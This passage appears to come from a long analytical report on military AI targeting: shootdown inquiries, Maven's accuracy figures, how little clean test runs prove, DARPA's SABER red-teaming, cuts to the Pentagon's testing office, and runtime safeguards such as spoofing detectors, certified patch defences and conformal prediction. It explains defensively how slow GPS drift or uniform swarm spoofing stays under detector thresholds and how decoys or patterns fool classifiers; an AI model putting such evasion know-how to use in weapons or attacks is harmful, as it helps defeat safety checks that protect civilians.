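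With the same criteria and the same silent IFF, a fully automatic Patriot would also have fired at the Tornado, perhaps sooner, so the Vincennes case is not a reason to let the computer decide alone. A person can add protection by using information the computer lacks, such as a list of returning aircraft. The Patriot crew had little such information, and the Iranian operator received none.

On Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. A report repeated over a voice circuit can be mistaken for confirmation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a captain thinks there is a 20% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and a report of a descent is five times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is not. One report raises the chance to about 56%. Four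 independent reports would raise it to over 99%, but if three of them only repeat the first, it should stay at about 56%.

Even a careful person may fire at a fairly low probability when the crew's own lives are at stake. Suppose a crew considers letting a missile through ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If *p* is the probability that the object is a missile, firing causes less expected harm whenever:

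10 · p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 ≈ 9%

At that threshold, ten out of eleven objects the crew fired at would be harmless. The pressure to fire remains even with a human in the loop, but better identification removes it, as does any defence that lets the crew wait longer before firing.

These cases are also a biased sample, because inquiries normally follow mistaken shots and rarely follow ones that somebody prevented. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf area in 1988, and American crews let nearly all of them pass. Gettysburg's third target also survived, though that alone does not show that a person corrected the mistake. The inquiries therefore show how human judgement can fail, but not how often it prevents a shootdown.

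Machine learning could make some of these failures harder to investigate. The RAF board could read the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network has no such list, so investigators would have to test it on many examples to find out why it mistook a jet for a missile. The other causes, such as missing codes or a misaligned radar, would look much the same in a system with a modern classifier. None of the causes described here required an enemy to deceive the radar.

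| Case | Main technical cause | Main human cause | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | IFF reply probably from another aircraft; no live altitude on the large screens | Crew reported a descent that was not happening, and nobody checked it | About 3 min 40 s |
| RAF Tornado | Criteria too broad; no IFF reply | Crew trusted the classification, as their training encouraged | About 1 min |
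| Flight 752 | Radar misaligned by about 107 degrees | Command did not reply, and the operator fired without approval | Under 5 min |
| F/A-18 and Gettysburg | Failed equipment | Poor teamwork and too little joint training | A few minutes |

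## How accurate are these systems, and what can tests prove?

Inquiries into shootdowns can explain individual errors, but they can't show how often a system makes them. Measuring the error rate requires counting right and wrong answers under known conditions, and armed forces have published few such counts for target-recognition software.

### The published figures

The best-known figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions like bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They may not reflect Maven's current accuracy, because they predate the dozens of changes made to it after the Minab strike and may come from models it no longer uses.

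An overall accuracy figure like 60% depends heavily on the mix of pictures in the test. Suppose Maven was right 30% of the time in bad weather. If a quarter of the test pictures showed bad weather, it must have been right on 70% of the others to average 60%. If half of them did, it must have been right on 90% of the others. A commander planning a winter operation needs the bad-weather figure, which can't be worked out from the average alone.

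The figure also leaves out false alarms. In the earlier example of a district with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% meant that about 6% of alerts were correct. With the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 86% would be correct.

Most forces would use both analysts and software, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show who should do the work. Suppose the two figures are hit rates and the errors are independent. If analysts look only at what the software has flagged, the pair finds about 50% of targets (0.60 × 0.84), fewer than the analysts would find alone. If both search every picture and the force accepts a find from either, they find about 94%, but the force also gets false alarms from both. The article gives no bad-weather figure for the analysts, so it is unclear whether their lead over the software grows or shrinks in snow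 or fog.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a newer figure in March 2026. He said automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is a developer's estimate from experience, not a published test result, and it describes how many targets the software finds, not how often its alerts are right. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works better in large offensives against unhidden targets. His company still leaves the final strike command to an operator.

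The third figure comes from a 2021 account of an experimental US Air Force program. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The software was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He did not say how many images the test used, and the result is too old to describe current software, but software can still be overconfident when its input differs from its training data.

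### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training pictures, including features that just happen to appear with the target. If most of the tanks in those pictures stand on summer grass, the software may depend on the contrast between a dark hull and a green field. Snow covers both the grass and the hull's edges, and a city has walls, shadows and parked cars where farmland has open ground.

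A new sensor can change how a target looks just as much. A launcher's wheels, cab and missile are visible from the side, but from above it may look like little more than a long rectangle, as many lorries do. Damage can also cause errors, because a tank that has lost its turret no longer has the outline the software learned. The software may miss a damaged tank that can still fire, or send a second drone after a wreck.

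Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, calls algorithms "brittle AI" when they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Armies struggle to get the varied training data that would make these algorithms less brittle. They may have many overhead pictures of a weapon but hardly any from other angles. Russian and Chinese missiles are also much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial pictures generated from real ones. These help only to the extent that they match what the camera will record, and they may leave out the mud, netting and damage that cause errors.

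### Why confidence can stay high

Many classifiers turn their scores into a confidence figure with a formula called softmax. For two classes with scores *a* and *b*, it is:

confidence in the first class = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The software's confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. If "launcher" scores 5.0 and "lorry" scores 2.8, the difference is 2.2 and the confidence is 90%. A crane lorry that resembles neither class might score 1.0 for "launcher" and −1.2 for "lorry". Both scores are much lower, but the difference is still 2.2, so the software again reports 90%.

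New conditions can even raise confidence. Suppose the lead of "launcher" over "lorry" comes mainly from one feature, a long bright edge, and low sun makes that edge twice as strong as in any training picture. In a simple classifier, the lead doubles to 4.4 and confidence rises to 99%, because the formula doesn't lower confidence for pictures unlike those used in training.

Engineers call a confidence figure calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so that software reporting 90% confidence is right about 90 times in 100. They can adjust the figure using a set of test pictures, but the adjustment may fail in conditions the set did not include. An operator who trusted the Air Force program's 90% figure would have expected 10 errors in 100 answers and got about 75. If every answer had carried that 90% figure, a rule to withhold answers with confidence below 80% would not have stopped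 any of them.

### What a clean test record shows

Even a perfect test score leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

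p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The table uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for very short runs.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

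Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 4,700 trials in all. Public demonstrations prove very little. In the Florida test described earlier, three drones destroyed three targets. Even if those were independent trials, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

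Independence is easy to lose, because successive video pictures tend to share the same errors. A standard correction for groups of related pictures is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here *m* is the number of pictures in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 flights of 100 pictures and ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 pictures provide as much information as about 59 independent trials. This raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 5%.

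The bound also holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. To show the same low rate for each combination of four seasons, three kinds of terrain and two sensors, they would need 24 sets of 3,000 trials, or 72,000 trials. Nobody can fly that many test missions with a munition, so developers turn to simulation. Simulated trials are cheap, but their bound applies only to the simulation, and someone still has to show that the simulation matches real conditions.

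### An enemy who looks for the failure

All of this assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, but an enemy who adapts chooses cases because the system fails on them.

Suppose one unusual arrangement of nets and tyres always makes the software mistake a lorry for a launcher, and it appears by chance in one scene in 10,000. A test of 3,000 random scenes has a 74% chance of missing it (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Testers who saw no failures would report a failure rate below 0.1%, which would be correct for random scenes. If an enemy discovers the arrangement and uses it in one engagement in ten, the failure rate rises to about 10%, a hundred times the reported bound. More random trials would help only if they happened to include the arrangement.

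*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military uses of civilian research, states that tests under normal conditions give no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active. That is slightly too strong, since a model that does badly in normal conditions is unlikely to do well against an adversary, but a good score in normal conditions doesn't show that the model will work under attack. The white paper recommends search-based testing, in which software searches simulated scenes for ones that cause failures. This could find failures under weak GPS or adversarial patterns before anyone fields the weapon. The white paper lists full jamming and spoofing as next steps.

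Changing the software is a good defence against a known weakness, but the 3,000 clean trials tested the old version, so they are weaker evidence about the new one. A developer who retrains a model every month must either repeat much of the testing or argue that the change could not have introduced new errors. That argument is hard to make for a neural network, because retraining can alter its response to any picture.

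### GARD and SABER

Testers can simulate enemy attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. The programme worked on methods for evaluating attacks against machine-learning systems, including vision systems. It dates from an earlier stage of research, when most experiments took place on computers or in laboratories.

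DARPA's newer programme, SABER, is meant to attack complete systems in realistic surroundings. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA explains that earlier researchers mostly had full control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, so their findings may not carry over to military operations. The agency's programme summary, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield AI remain largely unknown. This uncertainty also means that the attacks may be weaker in the field than in the laboratory.

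SABER funds a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack existing military systems. The team may combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model itself. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links, as researchers did in the experiments described in earlier sections.

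The plan has two nine-month exercises, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone, and each includes four experiments. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, measures the red team's effectiveness as:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to *P*, and the three weights θ add up to one. Performance means average speed for the vehicle and the share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed for the drone. Bastian's slides list the drone's failure rate as the figure under attack, but a more damaging attack would then raise *R*, so he must mean the success rate. The goal is to raise *R* by 40% between the first experiment and the last.

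*R* can rise even when an attack does no more damage to the system. With equal weights and invented starting values of 0.8 for *P*, 0.6 for *T* and 0.4 for *C*, halving the time and cost raises *R* by 38%, even though the vehicle loses no more speed. This makes sense for judging a red team, since a cheap, quick attack is more dangerous than a slow one, but it is less useful for judging a weapon. The planned measures would count both a drone that strikes the wrong lorry and one that crashes into a tree as failed missions, so they would not give a rate of misidentification.

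SABER's contracts are recent, and its results do not appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that covers physical attacks and includes field tests. Part of the programme is classified, so the most useful findings may stay secret.

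Even complete results would not yield a bound like 3/n, because a failed attack shows only that this team did not find a way in with the time and budget it had. A successful attack does prove that a weakness exists.

### The office that checks the tests

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing. The military services carry out the tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons that performed badly, and its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. Bastian named DOT&E as one of SABER's partners.

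In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to shrink. He said an internal review had found redundant work outside its legal duties and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists DOT&E's posts and the programmes it oversees.

| | Before the order | After the order | January 2026 |
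|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Of these, cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Weapon programmes overseen | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | – |

A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gives a higher starting count of 126 civilian posts before the order, also citing GAO's audit. By either count, the testing office had recovered only part of its staff by January.

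DOT&E removed some programmes from its list after they finished testing or the Pentagon cancelled them, so the shorter list does not by itself show neglect. But the staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that these staff identified gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge whether a test included realistic jamming and spoofing.

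Fast-track programmes are a particular concern because small drones and their software change quickly. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's main fast-track route. Its staff feared the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse without any effect on safety. That is plausible for a familiar kind of missile with an experienced test team, but less convincing for AI under electronic attack, where Bastian says the Pentagon lacks suitable test grounds and established methods.

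The cuts also affected the office's independence, because DOT&E lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had helped them stand up to the services. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) cites unnamed sources who linked the order partly to the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. Hegseth's memo does not give this reason.

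By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from public view. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An enemy who adapts can exploit a published weakness, but the argument is much weaker for reports that had been online for years, since any serious adversary probably has copies. Outsiders have lost one of their few sources of independent judgement on whether a weapon worked.

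The Pentagon wants to rely more on experience in the field. In October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, its effort to adopt autonomous weapons faster, wrote that systems would be chosen for expansion based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, MeriTalk reports. Combat exposes systems to an enemy that adapts, which test ranges lack, but it rarely yields a reliable count of errors. After a drone burns a lorry behind enemy lines, its operators may never learn whether it was the one they had marked, and they may record the strike as a success.

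## Can a system notice that its picture is wrong and hold fire?

Testing can't cover every condition a weapon will meet, so engineers also build checks that run during the mission. These look for signs of bad data or an unreliable classification, and some can block an engagement. Most published evidence about these checks comes from simulations and civilian vehicles.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

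A drone's Kalman filter predicts its position from the inertial sensors, so it can reject a GPS reading that falls too far from the prediction. It accepts the reading if the gap between the two satisfies:

gap² / (P + R) ≤ τ

As before, *P* and *R* are the variances of the prediction and the measurement, and τ is the threshold. The software divides the gap between the prediction and the measurement by its expected spread because a 20-metre gap is suspicious just after a good position fix but normal after a minute without one.

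If the errors follow a bell curve and the filter has realistic values for *P* and *R*, the left-hand side follows a chi-square distribution. Designers can then choose τ to give a particular false-alarm rate. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), a paper on locating moving radio devices, sets it at the 99th percentile, so the filter rejects about one good reading in 100. Suppose the typical error is 3 metres for the prediction and 4 metres for GPS. The expected spread is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres, and the filter rejects any gap above about 13 metres along one axis, so it would immediately reject a false jump of 500 metres.

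A slow drift passes because the filter follows it. With these errors, the filter moves its estimate 36% of the way towards each accepted reading (9 / 25). If a spoofer shifts the GPS position by 0.5 metres every second and the filter takes one reading per second, the gap settles at:

0.5 / 0.36 ≈ 1.4 metres

The gap stops growing at that size because each second's correction cancels that second's drift. It stays far below 13 metres, but after five minutes the false position is 150 metres from the true one. A filter that also estimates speed can treat the drift as real movement, which makes the gap even smaller.

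A lower threshold would catch more drifts but also reject more good readings. With the threshold at the 99th percentile and one reading per second, the filter would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. That many would do little harm if the filter only skips those readings, but would be far too many if each alarm cancels an attack. *IM-GIV* (2024), a scheme for checking combined satellite, inertial and camera navigation, allows a false-alarm probability of only 10⁻⁵ per hour. In the example above, that would raise the limit from 13 to about 30 metres and let a spoofer cause larger position errors without being detected.

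Some autopilots also count how many readings they reject. Jung and colleagues explain that PX4 scales its test so that it rejects any reading with a ratio above 1, and that it treats a long run of rejections as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. This catches a persistent large error, but it misses a spoofer who shifts the readings gradually enough that none is rejected.

Rejecting outliers can also distort the filter's later checks on itself. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that the accepted gaps are smaller on average than the full set, even when the filter is working perfectly. For a two-dimensional position, the average squared gap is about 5% too small with a 99% threshold and about 26% too small with a 90% threshold. Software that adjusts *R* to match the accepted gaps will overestimate the sensor's accuracy, tighten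 the test and begin to reject good readings. The self-driving software in the "Drift with Devil" experiments rejected correct lidar readings for a different reason, which was that false GPS had already moved its estimate.

### Looking for a trend

A drift that no single reading reveals may show up in many readings together. Ordinary errors fall on both sides of the prediction and largely cancel, while a steady drift pushes the gap between reading and prediction in one direction. In the example, the average of 100 gaps should be within about 0.5 metres of zero without drift (5 / √100). An average of 1.4 metres is 2.8 times the expected error, which is reasonable grounds for an alarm, but by then the false position has moved 50 metres.

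Slower drifts take much longer to detect. A drift ten times slower produces a gap ten times smaller, so the software needs 100 times as many readings, which take nearly three hours to collect. On a ten-minute flight, a drift of about 0.2 metres per second would just reach the alarm level at the end, after moving the position about 120 metres. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the inertial sensors have no steady error.

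One common method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up the part of each gap that exceeds a small allowance and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares it with the single-reading chi-square test against an attacker who never triggers an alarm. For false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, the theoretical limit on the resulting error is at least twice as large with the chi-square test. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) warns that an attacker who does trigger alarms, but only at the normal false-alarm rate, can cause arbitrarily large errors unless the system has additional checks.

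Simulations confirm the advantage of looking at trends. In *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) gave a simulated PX4 drone a slowly growing accelerometer and gyroscope error. A conventional detector reacted after about 40 seconds, when a clear tracking error had appeared, while a monitor that averaged recent prediction errors reacted after about 12. The monitor runs outside the autopilot and relies on telemetry, so a ground-based version would stop working if jamming cut the link. It only issues a warning, which another component or a person has to act on.

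A car gives such a detector better information than a drone does, because its speed over the ground can be measured from its wheels. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a neural network trained to compare GPS movement with a vehicle's own motion data, such as speed and steering angle. On two of three sets of real driving data, the network scored 0.95 and 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are right. The set on which it scored 0.98 contained only two changes from normal driving to an attack, and the network detected both within four readings. The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the motion sensors.

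Small drones must often rely on cheap inertial sensors for this comparison. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) reports that researchers consider the method promising for smartphones but difficult because phone sensors are of limited quality. Sharifi and colleagues still list combined satellite and inertial spoofing detection for low-cost autopilots as future research. They also note that limits on size, weight and power rule out defences that larger aircraft can carry.

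False time signals pose the same problem. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) tests a detector for mobile phone networks, which need closely matched clocks. The detector caught over 95% of drifts of at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second within five minutes, but few of those at 0.1. The slower drift adds up to only 30 nanoseconds in that time, or nine metres of signal travel, but the error would keep growing on a longer flight.

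### Comparing drones in a swarm

Drones in a swarm can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with their GPS positions. If a spoofer moves one drone's position by 10 metres, its distances to the others no longer match. If the spoofer moves every drone's position by the same amount *c*, they still match:

(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂

Here *z₁* and *z₂* are the reported positions of two drones. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated this attack on eight drones. A drift of 20 centimetres per second moved the swarm about 10 metres, and in 20 runs none of the autopilots' built-in alarms went off.

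A separate monitor that examined each drone's prediction errors over time detected the attack in all 20 runs at every speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. In a series of slower attacks, it detected all ten at 1 centimetre per second but only one in ten at 0.5 centimetres per second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Because the monitor analysed recordings after the flights, the results show that the drones' own data contained evidence of the attack, but not that an autopilot would have acted on it in time.

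Such an alarm shows that GPS is wrong without giving the correct position. That is enough for a weapon to hold fire, but it needs another source of position to continue its mission. Park and Yoo gave four of the eight drones an "anchor", such as a camera that recognises a landmark at a known location. Software then used the anchors and the measured distances to locate the other four drones with a median error of 0.39 metres.

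The anchors can drift too, which limits how slow an attack they can reveal. If an anchor's error grows by up to γ centimetres per second, the slowest attack that the detector can reliably catch is:

2γ / (1 − t/T)

*T* is the length of the flight and *t* is the time before the attack starts. With γ at 1 and an attack starting a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is about 2.7 centimetres per second. Measurement noise raised the limit by another 1.3 centimetres per second in the simulation. Anchors that fail together are a bigger problem, as a joint failure rate of 10% cut the detection rate from 100% to 17%. The whole study was simulated, and a spoofer would find it very hard to shift a large swarm this uniformly in the field.

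### What agreement between sensors proves

Sensor fusion can catch an error that is plausible in one sensor's data but conflicts with another's. If an enemy deceives a camera 5% of the time and a radar 5% of the time, and the deceptions are independent, both sensors report the same false target at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

Now suppose one common cause, such as a good decoy, deceives both sensors 2% of the time, and the independent errors occur as before in the remaining cases. The combined rate is:

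0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%

This is about nine times the original figure. A third sensor with the same weakness would lower the risk only to 2.0%, because nearly all of what remains comes from the decoy. An extra sensor therefore helps most if it depends on something different from the existing ones. Two cameras that share a GPS receiver, a map or a set of training pictures may fail together even if different companies made them.

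The rule for combining the sensors also matters. The table assumes that each sensor independently reports a false object 5% of the time and misses a real one 5% of the time.

| Rule | False object accepted | Real object missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 5% |
| Both sensors must detect it | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Either sensor is enough | 9.75% | 0.25% |

A cautious weapon with two sensors would use different rules for targets and bystanders. It would require both sensors to confirm a launcher, but hold fire if either one detected a person beside it. If it instead required both sensors to confirm every object, it would be more likely to miss a bystander. If it accepted either sensor's detection, it would be more likely to mistake something else for a launcher. However, an enemy could exploit the cautious design to protect a launcher by making one sensor detect a person who isn't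 there.

Many fusion systems do not apply a clear voting rule. Some combine raw data before detecting anything, while others match the objects that each sensor has found. Zhang and colleagues explain that a false reading affects the combined result only if it dominates the fusion. An attacker may therefore need to deceive only the sensor the software weights most heavily.

Little research has tested how well combining data from several sensors, known as sensor fusion, protects against attacks. Of the 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles that Khan and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only seven tested attacks on fusion systems, and some of those attacks manipulated only one sensor. Researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop their own attack. Fusion may still work, but designers don't yet have a reliable estimate of how much protection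 it gives.

Khan and colleagues also tried to show that matching false data could deceive a fused system. They inserted a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The software detected the nonexistent pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. This is weak evidence about fusion, because they describe their detector, PointPillars, as using only lidar data. They also edited the recordings instead of deceiving real sensors.

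### Making the classifier harder to fool

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for attacks by including them in its lessons. For each training picture, the software computes a harmful change, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway:

minimise, over θ, the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from the section on patterns, with the same limit on δ. The outer part is the designer's response, where θ is the network's adjustable values.

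The extra robustness somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained one of the strongest such classifiers on a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It was right about 94% of the time on unaltered pictures and 74% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The best ordinary classifiers approach 100% on unaltered pictures, but such attacks can reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to almost zero.

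Even a small loss matters when targets are rare. In the district with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, an increase in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8% would reduce the share of alerts that are correct from about 15% to 10%. The training also protects mainly against the kind of change it included. A network hardened against faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a bold printed pattern, a net or snow. The RAND team's retraining against metal reflectors worked well because its designers knew which change to include.

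A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee within a stated limit. *PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, describes one that protects against a single printed patch. The software moves a blank mask across the picture so that at least one position hides the whole patch, and classifies each masked version. If the answers disagree, it adds a second mask and compares again. If the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, no single patch up to the stated size can change the final answer for that picture.

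On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of pictures without a patch. Its guarantee held for 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Such a guarantee is much stronger evidence than surviving a list of known attacks. But a pattern on a car's roof can cover far more than 2% of the picture once the software has cropped it to the car. The method also has to classify each picture dozens of times, which is a heavy load for a small drone's computer.

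A weapon's software could abstain when it classifies the masked pictures differently, instead of trying to work out the right class.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

A classifier can also abstain when a picture doesn't resemble its training data. In the earlier example, a launcher (scores of 5.0 and 2.8) and an unfamiliar crane lorry (1.0 and −1.2) both got 90% confidence. A simple familiarity measure also takes account of how high the scores are:

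familiarity = ln(eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two scores. The launcher gets about 5.1 and the crane lorry about 1.1, so a threshold of 3 would reject only the crane lorry. Other methods measure how far a picture is from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

These methods work best on objects that are plainly different from familiar ones, and less well when an unfamiliar object shares a strong feature with a familiar one. If low sun doubles both of the crane lorry's scores, the system's confidence rises, and the lorry's measured familiarity may rise too. An attacker with the software can also design a pattern that keeps familiarity high. A good decoy passes easily because its makers design it to look like a typical launcher.

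The threshold again involves a trade-off. Suppose the software flags 80% of unfamiliar vehicles and 5% of familiar ones. In a district with 20 unfamiliar vehicles among 1,000, it flags 16 unfamiliar vehicles and 49 familiar ones, and misses four unfamiliar vehicles. Checking for unfamiliar objects also doesn't reveal an outdated record. Such a detector could have classed the school at Minab as an ordinary building.

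### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The designer first runs the finished classifier on labelled pictures that it did not see in training. For each one, the software calculates an error score, 1 minus the confidence it gave the correct class. With *n* pictures and an accepted error rate α, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position:

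(n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 pictures and α at 1%, this is the 990th score. Suppose it is 0.9. For each new picture, the software then lists every class with at least 10% confidence. A picture rated 70% "launcher", 25% "lorry" and 5% "tank" gets the set "launcher or lorry", and a weapon designed to be cautious holds fire. If only "launcher" reaches 10%, the set contains one class and the weapon may continue to its other checks.

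The set includes the correct class at least 99% of the time on average. This holds however the classifier works, if the new picture comes from the same mix as the 999 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

The guarantee is an average over all vehicles, so the errors can still be concentrated in one class. Of the 1,000 vehicles in the district, it allows about 10 to have sets that leave out the correct class. In the worst case, all 10 are harmless lorries whose sets contain only "launcher". If the 10 real launchers also get that set, half of the vehicles the software clears for attack are lorries, even though it has met the 99% target. Designers can set a separate error limit for each class, but they then need enough labelled examples of every class that could be confused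 with a target.

The guarantee lapses when conditions shift, because the new picture is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If the designer calibrated with summer pictures and snow pushes 30% of the winter scores above the limit, the sets contain the correct class only 70% of the time. Statisticians can correct for a known change in the mix of pictures by giving some calibration pictures more weight. But a commander rarely knows the new mix precisely enough to do this, and an enemy who chooses the pictures can keep changing it.

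### When holding fire is the better choice

An abstention rule compares the expected costs of firing and holding fire. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a valid target, *C_w* the cost of a wrong strike and *C_m* the cost of missing a valid target. Firing has the lower expected cost if:

(1 − p) · C_w < p · C_m

Rearranging this gives:

p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99 / 100 = 0.99. The same formula gave the low threshold for the frightened air defence crew in the section on shootdowns, because that crew considered a missed missile the worse error. Commanders and governments have to decide how bad each error is before engineers can calculate the threshold.

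The rule fails if *p* is wrong. Suppose the software reports 0.99 and the true probability is 0.90. The expected loss from firing is then 0.10 × 99 = 9.9, compared with 0.90 for holding fire, so the rule leads to firing even though its expected loss is 11 times higher. Over 100 such decisions, a commander relying on the reported probability would expect one wrong strike, but the average would be ten. Field systems can be far more overconfident.

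A classifier can be well calibrated in training and still give the wrong *p* in the field because targets are rarer there. If half the vehicles in its training data were launchers, a confidence of 99% means a launcher is 99 times as likely as another vehicle to produce that picture. In the district, other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1. The two ratios cancel, so the true probability that the vehicle is a launcher is 50%.

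The classifier's confidence also covers only part of what *p* should mean. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the class is right, a 97% chance that the track still belongs to the vehicle the commander approved and a 96.6% chance that the record is current. If these are independent, the probability that all three are right is:

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.966 ≈ 93%

A weapon that compares only the first figure with the threshold would be at the limit for firing, while one that uses the product of all three would hold fire. The other two figures are hard to estimate, but leaving them out is the same as assuming they are 100%.

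Holding fire may mean passing the decision to a person. An older opinion article in IEEE Spectrum argues that people are a good safeguard against adversarial patterns because they would not mistake a turtle for a rifle. It adds that they may not have time to look, and that software on the sensor may already have discarded the original picture. A drone that keeps the uncertain images and sends them with its request for a decision gives the operator a better chance of catching the error, if the link still works.

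An enemy can also exploit abstention by making real targets look odd enough for the software to hold fire. This is a real military disadvantage, much like letting a jammer stop an attack. If it happens often, a force may be tempted to lower the confidence threshold for firing, which would remove the safeguard even though the software has no fault.

### A simple monitor with the power to stop

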